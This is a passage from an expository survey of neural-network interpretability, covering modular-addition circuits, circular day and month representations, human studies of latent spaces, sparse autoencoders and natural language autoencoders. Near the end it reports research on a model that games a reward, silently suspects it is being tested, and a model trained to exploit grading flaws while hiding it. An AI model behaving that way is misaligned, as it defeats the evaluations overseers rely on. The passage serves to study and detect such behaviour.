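The midpoint of 8 and 5 lies at 195°, at a distance of 0.71 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 390° again, so the answer is 1. The sum 10 + 3 has the same answer, but its midpoint lies at 15° and only 0.26 from the centre. The correct answer therefore scores 0.71 for one sum and 0.26 for the other, whereas the Clock gives it 1.00 both times. The Pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is the exact centre whatever the answer is. This happens for both 10 + 4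 and 9 + 3, although the answers are 2 and 0.

The Clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs, which attention can do. The Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is always within 0.17 of cos 2t. Two units that replace negative numbers with zero can together compute an absolute value, since |x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0).

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how trained networks with constant attention actually double the angle. Each hidden unit has its own phase φ, and the sum over a few hundred units approximates the integral

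∫ max(0, cos(s + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(2s − wc),

taken over a full turn, where s = w(a + b)/2 is the midpoint's angle. The angle s goes in and 2s comes out. In the network they studied most closely, the sum differed from the integral by only 3–5%.

### What told the networks apart

The midpoint depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so in a Pizza network a small change to Eₐ affects every score exactly as the same change to E_b would. In a Clock network, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other. Zhong and colleagues measured the cosine between the gradients of a score with respect to the two embeddings, and averaged it over 100 random combinations of a, b and c. This average, called gradient symmetry, was 99% for Model A and 33% for Model B. A network that multiplied exactly as in the Clock formula would have a cosine of cos(w(a − b)) for each pair of a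 and b, which averages zero over all pairs. By this measure, Model B is clearly not a Pizza network, but it isn't a pure Clock either.

Another measure, distance irrelevance, tests how much the correct answer's score depends on the difference a − b, which alone determines that score in the Pizza formula. Zhong and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of this score among input pairs with the same difference, averaged it over all differences, and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. The result is near 0 if the difference determines the score and near 1 if the difference is irrelevant. It was 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B.

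They also reduced Model A's embeddings to a single circle and calculated how much of the variance in all 205,379 scores (one for each combination of a, b and c) each formula explained. For each of three circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% and the Clock formula about 75%. Because the formulas share the factor cos(w(a + b − c)), the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even if the scores followed the Pizza formula perfectly. The 75% figure therefore isn't evidence that Model A is partly a Clock.

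Reducing the embeddings to one circle is also an ablation that tests for the Pizza algorithm. A Pizza network should fail on pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite each other on the remaining circle, so its accuracy should depend on a − b. Model A's accuracy fell to zero at particular differences, while Model B's did not vary with the difference.

### Visible circles with little effect, and circles that plots miss

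Model A's embeddings contain six circles. Three of them are enough for 99.7% accuracy. The other three are also visible in the embeddings but reach only 16.7%. Guessing would give 1.7%, so these circles carry usable information, but adding them to the main three raises accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

Each weaker circle is a companion to one of the main ones, and numbers nearly opposite on the main circle lie close together on its companion. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the companions formed early in training to compensate for the Pizza algorithm's weak spot, and that weight decay later reduced their role.

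A plot can also fail to show a circle that is there. Zhong and colleagues classified the embeddings as circular in only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task, and in 6–12% of networks with two to four layers. The others produced lines or looping curves. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) traced such curves to PCA, which sorts components by variance, so the two coordinates of one circle may not end up next to each other. One of the paper's networks used the frequencies 8, 25, 35 and 42. Plotting two components with the same frequency gave a circle, but plotting two with different frequencies gave a tangle of loops.

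This explains the odd plots better than it explains the 34%. Zhong and colleagues checked separately whether each component was a pure wave, so pairing the wrong components would not change that result.

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a transformer to divide modulo 97, but replaced the usual linear step that produces the scores with a small nonlinear network. The transformer reached about 95% accuracy on new problems with no circle in its embeddings, while a linear probe on the same activations was right only about 20% of the time. With other random starts, a circle appeared and the linear probe succeeded. The task therefore doesn't force a network to form a circle, so finding one gives some information about how the network works.

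### One algorithm or two?

McCracken and colleagues argue that Clock and Pizza networks carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A network's circles narrow down the answer more loosely, because each circle gives high scores to both the correct answer and its neighbours on that circle. The neighbours differ from circle to circle, so only the correct answer scores high on all of them. From this, they derive that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow with the logarithm of the modulus. Their counts in both kinds of transformer and in simpler networks fit that prediction well.

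They accept that very different circuits, Clock and Pizza, can perform the computation on each circle, so this account doesn't contradict Zhong and colleagues. But it is less informative about any one network, because it doesn't predict that some networks will have trouble with nearly opposite numbers.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the two architectures implement the same algorithm with equivalent geometry. They found that, just before the step that replaces negative values with zero, most hidden units have values close to cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′). If the two phases are equal in every unit, the units together depend only on the sum of the two points on the circle, and a plot of all inputs fills a disc, as in the Pizza algorithm. If the phases are unrelated, the inputs form a torus (a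 ring-shaped surface) in four dimensions, and neither case gives the Clock algorithm.

When they plotted such units from Zhong and colleagues' own Models A and B, both showed the disc, and two components explained more than 99% of the variance. The phases were also distributed similarly across 703 trained networks of each architecture.

Their other measurements fit the claim less well. They recalculated gradient symmetry over every combination of a, b and c and found that the values for learned and constant attention overlap, so the measure can't classify every network. But the two distributions still differed considerably. The distance between them was 0.78, compared with 0.97 between learned attention and a network that simply adds the embeddings. They also report that a few units in networks with learned attention contain a term of the Clock's form. A disc can explain 99% of the variance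 and still miss such a term, even if the term matters to the output.

Yip and colleagues found a similarity from the other direction. In a network with the same architecture as Model A, the Clock formula fitted the complete scores better than the Pizza formula, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. (A pure Clock would give 1 and about 0.81.) Most hidden units also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which adds a term proportional to

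−cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)).

For opposite numbers, −cos(w(a − b)) equals 1, so this term raises the correct answer's score exactly where the Pizza formula gives 0. If the term has a weight of 0.4, it lowers the score from 1 to 0.6 when a and b are equal, leaves it at 0.71 when they are a quarter turn apart, and raises it from 0 to 0.4 when they are opposite. The scores become much more like a Clock's, but they still depend only on a − b, so distance irrelevance would stay low.

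Zhong and colleagues had derived the same formula for Model A's companion circles. They got their 99% fit for the Pizza formula by isolating one circle at a time, which removes its companion, so the fit describes part of the computation and not necessarily all of it. The companions may also matter more than their 0.3 percentage points of accuracy suggest, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores highest, not on its margin over the others.

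Together, these studies make the division into two algorithms look less sharp than it did in 2023, but the networks differ too much in gradient symmetry to be called equivalent. The circles in the embeddings cannot show whether the networks use the same algorithm, because both architectures have them.

### Days and months in language models

Larger models trained on ordinary text contain circles too. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for them with sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. They grouped directions that point in similar ways, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results with PCA. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right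 order. In Mistral 7B, a newer model with 7 billion parameters, the days and months did too.

Engels and colleagues displayed the components that showed each circle most clearly, usually the second and third. Selecting plots this way can make noise look meaningful, but the calendar order of the days and months is good evidence that the structure exists. Noise would be unlikely to produce that order, since seven points can go around a circle in 360 different orders, ignoring rotations and reflections, and twelve points in about 20 million.

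To see whether models use the circular arrangement, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and took the highest-scoring day or month as the answer. The table shows the number of correct answers.

| Model | Days (out of 49) | Months (out of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

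GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing, so a circle of days doesn't show that a model can do calendar arithmetic.

### Circles from word statistics

A circle can form without the model doing any arithmetic, because texts that mention Monday are more likely to mention Tuesday than Thursday. Suppose a model learns a vector for each day, and the dot product of two vectors depends only on how far apart the days are in the week. The dot product is 10 for a day with itself, 6 for neighbouring days, 3 for days two apart and 2 for days three apart. PCA on these seven vectors gives day t the coordinates cos(2πt/7) and sin(2πt/7), up to scale and rotation, so the days lie on a circle. These two components account for 66% of the variance.

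The circle follows from symmetry. Moving every day forward by one leaves the table of dot products unchanged, and the principal components of any table with this symmetry are waves around the week. When similarity falls off smoothly with distance, the slowest wave, which rises and falls once per week, has the most variance. Its sine and cosine versions have equal variance, so they are the first two components, and plotting one against the other gives the circle.

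Real word counts are less regular, since people write about weekends differently from Tuesdays. But *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites Karkada and colleagues (2026) and Prieto and colleagues (2026) as showing that statistical regularities in training data can produce this kind of geometry.

If the statistics of the text would produce a circle whether or not the model computes with it, finding the circle is weak evidence that the model does. A statistical origin isn't evidence against use either, because later layers can use a circle that arose for other reasons.

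### Moving a day around the circle

Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles by intervening on them:

1. Record the activation at the word for the starting day, such as "Monday", in every prompt.
2. Reduce these activations to five principal components and fit a linear map from them to a circle, with each day at its own angle.
3. In one prompt, replace the starting day's position on the circle with that of another day, such as Thursday.
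4. Set everything else in the activation to its average over all the prompts, so that no other part of it can reveal the original day.
5. Run the remaining layers and compare the score of the original answer with the score of the answer for the new day.

If the model reads the starting day from the circle, it should now complete "Two days from Monday is" with Saturday instead of Wednesday. In the early layers, this edit worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. It usually worked better than replacing only the five principal components, perhaps because the rest of the activation still contained traces of the old day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the end of the prompt.

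The circle that the sparse autoencoder found in Mistral also passed the test. At layer 8, edits in its plane put the new answer ahead by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for the circle fitted to the prompts. When the researchers applied both layer-8 circles at layer 6, the fitted circle had no effect, but the autoencoder's circle still put the new answer ahead by 2.32. The autoencoder's circle came from a search that used no labels or arithmetic prompts, so its success is unlikely to result from fitting to the prompts.

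The edited activations are unnatural, but damage alone is unlikely to shift the model's output toward the correct answer for a different starting day. The result is good evidence that these models can use this plane to determine the day.

Arranging the days of the week in a circle doesn't show that a model adds by moving around that circle. Later layers could identify the day from seven points in any arrangement. Gupta and colleagues cite a finding by Feucht and colleagues (2026) that a model can represent cyclic concepts in a circle without using the circle for the calculation. The title of the Feucht paper describes Llama's method as base-10 addition.

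Engels and colleagues also tested positions that no day occupies, using 100 angles and distances from zero to twice the circle's radius from its centre. Mistral's preferred answer depended mainly on the angle. This supports the idea that the angle encodes the day, but doesn't show whether positions between two days represent anything in the model.

### What lies between the days

Engels and colleagues saw signs that Mistral's circle for the days of the week represents time continuously. "Very early on Monday" moved the activation for Monday towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday.

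Gupta and colleagues tested this idea, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations for each day and interpolated a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, so only those seven points come from data. When they moved an early-layer activation around the curve in equal steps, the output changed little near each day and quickly in between. Small changes to the activation also had the least effect near the seven days, and these regions extended inwards and outwards from the curve like spokes.

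Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) had reported smooth changes when they moved around a similar curve, but they edited a layer close to the output. Gupta and colleagues also found smoother changes when they edited near the output, but they found steps when they edited an early layer, which leaves more layers to process the edit.

Ordinary text doesn't seem to fill the gaps between days. Gupta and colleagues took thousands of web excerpts ending in the name of a day and found that the activations for each day were widely scattered. They then replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions, which removes whatever the preceding words contribute to all days equally. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 times the circle's radius, leaving seven distinct clusters. Uncertainty between two days doesn't fill the gaps either. For sentences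 such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved along one day's spoke towards the centre instead of across to the other day.

These results favour seven separate states over a continuous ring, though the sensitivity pattern is the weaker part of the evidence. Part of the pattern comes from changes in the scores of the day names, and researchers don't yet know how reliably low sensitivity identifies activations that occur naturally. Days are also separate categories, so a circle for a continuous property such as hue might behave differently.

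Clock time gave the clearest test of whether the circle represented time evenly. If it did, each day would take up 51°, and an hour near midnight would lie about 25° from the middle of its day. In prompts such as "It was {time} on {day}", stating the hour shifted the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", shifted it by similar amounts. A PCA plot showed the hour mainly along the first component and the days in a circle formed by the second and third. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the circle.

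Gupta and colleagues then tested this picture by changing activations on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation for the day halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it the same distance along the part of the difference between "early" and "late" that lies outside the circle's plane made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier in one direction and 1.1 hours later in the other. Moving it in a random direction outside the plane had almost no effect.

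## Testing whether people understand the space

Researchers can understand a circle of days because they already know the calendar, but most structure in a latent space has no familiar counterpart. For example, the digit classifier uses the direction w₄ − w₉ to tell 4s from 9s. A probe could find this direction, but a person sees only a list of 64 weights.

Even a space that stores familiar properties can be hard to use. Suppose the mixed coordinates from the disentanglement example, s + t and s − t, are two sliders in an image generator. To increase the thickness t without changing the slant s, a user has to raise the first slider and lower the second by the same amount. People could learn this for two sliders, but with five sliders that mix five properties in more complicated ways, they would probably need trial and error.

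### Rebuilding an image with sliders

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, turned this difficulty into a measurement. Their test applies to generative models, which convert a short list of numbers z into an image g(z). It has four steps:

1. Draw two lists, z and z′, and show the participant both images. The second image is the target.
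2. Provide a slider for each number in z. Moving a slider changes the first image immediately.
3. Display how well the two images agree. For black-and-white images, this is roughly the share of inked pixels that they have in common.
4. Move on when the agreement reaches 90%, or 75% for handwritten digits. Participants may skip a target after 30 seconds of active effort, or 45 seconds for digits.

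The software recorded how many targets participants matched, how long they took, how far they moved the sliders and how large the mismatch was along the way. They also rated the difficulty from 1 to 7.

Ross and colleagues first tried the test on models whose ranking was already fairly clear. One dataset contained simple shapes that varied in five known ways, such as size and rotation. The other contained curves, each the sum of a straight line and a sine wave. For each dataset, 15 paid online workers tried three models. The "true factors" model had one slider for each real property. An ordinary autoencoder had learned to compress and reconstruct the data, with nothing to encourage coordinates that each matched one property. A variational autoencoder fell between the two. The table shows the share of targets matched, next to the DCI disentanglement score.

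| Model | Shapes matched | DCI, shapes | Curves matched | DCI, curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True factors | 75% | 1.00 | 83% | 1.00 |
| Variational autoencoder | 51% | 0.40 | 63% | 0.40 |
| Autoencoder | 15% | 0.14 | 34% | 0.21 |

This agreement supports disentanglement scores as a rough guide to what people can use, at least for models with five coordinates.

A more conventional test, with objectively correct answers, failed to measure understanding of the same models. Participants saw an image and had to say whether one hidden coordinate was low, medium or high, using example images for each level. On the curves, they were right 81% of the time for the autoencoder and only 65% for the true factors. Interviews showed that people matched the image to the most similar examples without forming any idea of what the coordinate meant. Some of the true factors were also hard to judge from still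 images. For instance, a rotation near 0° looks almost the same as one near 360°, although one counts as low and the other as high.

Ross and colleagues used handwritten digits to compare methods that researchers believed differed in interpretability but had never tested with people. The study had 15 participants per model.

| Model | Sliders | Targets matched | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 38% | 5.6 |
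| Variational autoencoder | 5 | 40% | 5.9 |
| InfoGAN | 5 | 51% | 5.7 |
| β-TCVAE | 5 | 62% | 5.0 |
| β-TCVAE with digit labels | 5 | 73% | 3.4 |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 35% | 5.3 |
| β-TCVAE with digit labels | 10 | 71% | 4.4 |

InfoGAN and β-TCVAE are designed to produce disentangled coordinates. Models considered more interpretable were mostly easier to use. The exception was the variational autoencoder, which is considered more interpretable than an ordinary autoencoder, but people did about equally badly with both. With 15 people per model, a difference of ten points could be due to chance, but a gap as large as the one between 38% and 73% is unlikely to be.

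The winning model had an advantage because its training used the digit labels and its interface let people pick the digit directly. In a separate study, ten students talked through what they were doing, and all of them mentioned this. But they also understood some of the model's sliders. All five students who used the five-slider version independently gave one slider a name related to rotation or skew. Hardly anyone could name the autoencoder's sliders. Students who gave up on understanding it moved one slider at a time and watched the percentage, and one said this took so little attention that they could hold a conversation at the same time.

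Ross and colleagues found that their results don't fit the explanation that people matched more targets with some models simply because those models produce a smaller variety of images, which makes random movements succeed more often. People did better with the β-TCVAE with labels than with the version without, even though the version with labels reproduces a wider range of digits.

The study's selection of participants probably made the differences look smaller than they were. For the digits, the study excluded anyone who didn't match any targets. This left 42% of the people who tried the ten-slider autoencoder and 88% of those who tried the ten-slider β-TCVAE with labels. Counting the excluded people as zeros would lower the autoencoder's result from 35% to about 15%, and the β-TCVAE's from 71% to about 62%.

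Interactive reconstruction comes close to measuring whether a space is *understandable* as defined here, because people have to control what a model produces. It can't work on the digit classifier, which can't turn 64 numbers back into an image. Ross and colleagues also expect models with a hundred coordinates to overwhelm people, unless only a few matter at a time.

### Sparse autoencoders

For larger networks, researchers usually test one piece of the latent space at a time. The obvious pieces are neurons, the individual numbers in a layer's activation, but a single neuron often responds to several things that seem unrelated. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because networks store more concepts than they have neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts again by approximating each activation h as

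h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

where b is a constant vector, the d's are learned directions and the f's are their strengths. There are many more directions than numbers in h, but only a few strengths may differ from zero for any one input. Training makes the approximation as close as possible under that restriction. A direction together with its strength is called a feature, and a feature is active when its strength is above zero.

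### Pointing and describing

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) used such features to compare six vision transformers, which are networks that divide an image into patches. Two were trained on labelled images. The other four are foundation models, which are trained for general use. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with text. For most of the networks, the sparse autoencoder had 7,680 features, of which 38 could be active on any one patch.

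Earlier studies had shown people images that strongly activate a neuron, then asked which of two new images also activates it. Colin and colleagues repeated this with two older networks, but replaced the informative images with ones that activated the neuron only moderately. Participants should then have been right half the time, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, so they must have been able to guess some answers without the informative images. The original scores were 83% and 80%, which suggested that ResNet-50 was easier to interpret. But the informative images improved scores by 23 points for ResNet-50 and by more than 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses the order.

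In the new tests, participants see a synthetic image made to activate the feature, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heatmaps of where it is active in each. In the pointing test, they click where they expect the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the describing test, they write what they think the feature represents and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Neither test asks participants to choose between two images, so they can't answer by eliminating one.

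To score a click, let p be the share of pixels with no more heat than the clicked one, and m the same share for a pixel of average heat. The score is

s = 0.5 p/m if p < m, and s = 0.5 + 0.5 (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise.

If average heat falls at the 70th percentile (m = 0.70), a click at the 85th scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.30 = 0.75. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicks score 0.75 − 0.5m on average, or 0.40 in this example. Small hot spots raise m, so features that have them score slightly too low.

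Plausibility is the similarity, measured with CLIP, between a description and the most active parts of the nine photographs. Unrelated descriptions score about 0.19. CLIP was also one of the networks under test, but six other scoring models gave similar results. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The table gives the median scores for pointing (multiplied by 100), plausibility and agreement, and the average confidence.

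| Network | Training | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

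All four foundation models did worse than the similarly sized ViT-B on every measure except confidence. People were most confident about DINOv2, although it came last for pointing and agreement. This is direct evidence that people's confidence in their understanding can't replace a test of it.

The comparison may favour the networks trained on labels, because they learn to sort photographs into categories that people have named, and Colin and colleagues tested the features that mattered most for sorting photographs into ImageNet's categories. The foundation models might have done better with other images or another way of choosing features.

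Six networks are too few to support Colin and colleagues' conclusion that interpretability is unrelated to how well a network performs. By their method, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 in size to be significant, so even the −0.77 correlation between plausibility and performance at segmentation (outlining objects) was not significant. The data are compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong trade-off. The clearest positive result was that people did better with networks whose features were active in small, well-defined areas (the correlation with pointing was 0.91).

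### Letting a language model take the test

A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to examine, so researchers often let a language model do the work. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Run a large collection of text through the network and record where each feature is active.
2. Show a language model some passages that activate the feature and ask it for a short explanation, such as "units of measurement".
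3. Give only the explanation to a language model and ask it to predict where the feature will be active in new passages.

The prediction can take several forms. In simulation, the model estimates how strongly the feature activates on each word. In detection, it predicts only whether a passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it predicts whether a highlighted word activates the feature.

A detection score depends heavily on the passages used for comparison. Suppose a feature is active on days of the week only in sentences about flights, but its explanation is just "days of the week". Half the test passages activate the feature, and the rest are random passages, 5% of which mention a day. A model that follows the explanation classifies all the active passages and 95% of the random ones correctly, for a score of 97.5%. If all the comparison passages mentioned days in other contexts, the score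 would be 50%.

A feature can also have an accurate explanation without reflecting anything the network learned. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. The resulting features scored about as high on automated measures of interpretability as features from trained models.

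This can happen because a random network's activation at a word still depends on which word it is. A sparse autoencoder may therefore find a feature that is active only at "kilograms". The explanation "the word kilograms" would be correct and easy to understand, but it would describe the text rather than anything the network had learned. As with probes, a score from a trained network means little unless it is compared with the score from an untrained one.

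### Finding the odd one out

An interpretable feature can get a low score because its written explanation is poor. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) removed the explanation step. They count a feature as interpretable if people can tell passages that activate it from passages that don't, even if they can't describe the difference.

Paulo and Belrose's test for a feature shows five short passages. Four activate the feature, with the active words highlighted. The fifth activates other features but not this one, and has random words highlighted. The person taking the test has to find the fifth passage, and guessing succeeds 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves for 105 features from SmolLM2, a small language model. They were right 64% of the time on average, and 78% when the passages came from the top tenth of the feature's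 activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

The language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked the features similarly to people, with a correlation of 0.83, which supports using language models for the intruder test. Two other automated scores matched the human results less closely, with a correlation of 0.77 for fuzzing and 0.48 for detection.

Another version of the test checked whether a feature means the same thing at every activation strength. All five passages activated the feature, but one came from a different strength range. If features were only on or off, nobody could identify that passage except by guessing. When four passages had the strongest activations and one the weakest, the language model Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one 51% of the time. When four had the weakest and one the strongest, it did so only 13% of the time, below the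 20% expected from guessing. An explanation based on the strongest examples may therefore not hold for weaker ones.

The two people who took the test had designed it, so others may find the features less clear. Each feature had only 10 to 20 trials, which makes individual scores imprecise. At 15 trials, a true rate of 64% has a standard error of 12 percentage points. The test also does not address the problem of random networks, since a feature for a single word would be very easy to recognise.

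A stricter test is to replace a feature's real activations with predicted ones and see whether the network still works. Paulo and Belrose report mostly negative results from their own earlier attempt at this.

### Explanations that have to rebuild the activation

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method that describes a whole activation in ordinary sentences (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). They train two copies of the model they want to study. The first turns an activation h into text, and the second turns that text back into an activation ĥ. Training rewards both for making ĥ close to h. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which works like the R² of a probe but covers the whole activation. FVE reached 0.6 to 0.8 for three of Anthropic's Claude models.

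This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could invent a code that people can't read. To get them started in English, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained them on summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation. The results read well, but that is expected from a language model trained on summaries, so the researchers also ran several tests of whether the texts are accurate.

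They looked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French before converting them back. These changes should break a code that depends on particular words or their order, but the FVE fell only slightly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked the explanations' statements about the input, which anyone can compare with the original text. Many were false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an independent replication, reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 as 64% correct for statements about the general theme, 28% for names and 24% for details. For a passage on Korean history, for example, an explanation named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. True statements were more likely to recur at neighbouring words, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for repeated themes and distrusting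 single details.

The replication shows why a good FVE isn't enough to show that people understand the space. Its researchers trained natural language autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model, and in one version asked Claude to write false summaries for the first stage. After full training, that version had an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal version, although 99.3% of its statements were wrong. Even in the normal version, the share of correct statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main stage of training, while the FVE rose.

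Part of the reason may be that both versions usually quoted the last word of the input correctly, and this word alone carries a lot of information about the activation. Explanations that covered only the end of the text reached an FVE of 0.67. These results come from one small model with a fifth of the usual training documents, and Anthropic's explanations were correct much more often. But the results show that the second copy can rebuild an activation from false statements, as long as these vary with the input in a regular way.

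### Testing claims about hidden thoughts

Statements about the input are easy to check, but the more interesting ones concern what the model is planning or assumes, which can't be checked against any text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested these by editing the explanation and observing how the model's output changed. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation of its activation before the second line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation, edited related words to match, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then stopped using "rabbit" and mostly used "mouse" or "house" instead.

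Since the edit contained the word "mouse", it might have just made that word more likely. In another experiment, the model was supposed to give an odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd numbers much more common, and had a larger effect than a random change to the activation. This edit didn't mention the answer, so the result is better evidence that the explanation captured something the model uses.

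They also studied whether a model suspects that it is being tested when it doesn't say so. This can't be verified directly, so they changed conditions that should strengthen or weaken the suspicion. The explanations mentioned a test in 4% of ordinary coding conversations, and in more than 5% of conversations in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never voiced any suspicion. Rewriting the test prompts to look more realistic tended to reduce the mentions, and pushing the activations towards or away from "this is a test" raised or lowered them. These results support using the method to compare conditions, but not to estimate how often the model suspects a test, because the measure depends on how many words the researchers sample.

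In a practical test, an AI agent had to find out what was wrong with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in its grading and hide that it was doing so. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify the cause without seeing any training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But when agents could search only the pretraining documents, searching them worked well by itself and the explanations added nothing.

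The explanations also helped researchers diagnose a real fault. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the explanations repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker long before the reply began. The researchers therefore suspected, and then found, training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language. A correct prediction about something outside the explanation, such as these examples, is much stronger evidence of understanding than an explanation that sounds convincing.

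### Are the neurons already legible?

Both kinds of autoencoder are based on the assumption that people can't read a network's own units directly. Cammarata disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay that drew wide attention in October 2026. The essay argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the early evidence for superposition, and that most neurons have a function people can describe.

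The last layer of InceptionV1, an older image network, had seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with newer design features that help deep layers learn, keeping the same size and training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. In smaller versions, the neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, and did not combine unrelated things.

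For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which treats the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. About 90% of these sides had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Earlier projects found far fewer interpretable neurons. In one from 2023, only 1.7% counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to neurons that start with one pattern and expand to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

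Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single job. The second choice matters a lot, because a loose enough idea of relatedness can connect almost any two things. A fair check would have people sort the examples without knowing which belong together, and would include random directions for comparison.

*Media Monitor* (2026) summarised the objections that MIT Technology Review had gathered. Christopher Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall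 outlook. Cammarata accepted that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

The figures of 90% and 0.01% are compatible because they measure different things. Cammarata's figure is the share of neurons whose activity has a short description. Hilton's is an estimate of how much of the whole computation anyone can explain, and describing every neuron would not be enough to explain the computation. Suppose someone had described all 64 neurons in the digit classifier's second layer, and for an untidy digit the neurons that favour 4 contribute 20 points while those that favour 9 contribute 19. If the descriptions understate the total for 4 by 6%, someone relying on them would predict a 9 instead of a 4.

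### Evidence that followed the essay

In November, Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire published more detailed results on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). In each run, they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers, which it switches on selectively, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. A description of a neuron's strong activations therefore covers most of what the model uses. This doesn't mean that 92% of the neurons are unnecessary, because different ones are strongly active for different texts.

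AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, but random text makes this fairly easy, as the example of days and flights showed. In the harder simulation test, Tigges and colleagues disabled a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This tests both whether the model uses the neuron and whether the description captures what the neuron does, although only for strong activations.

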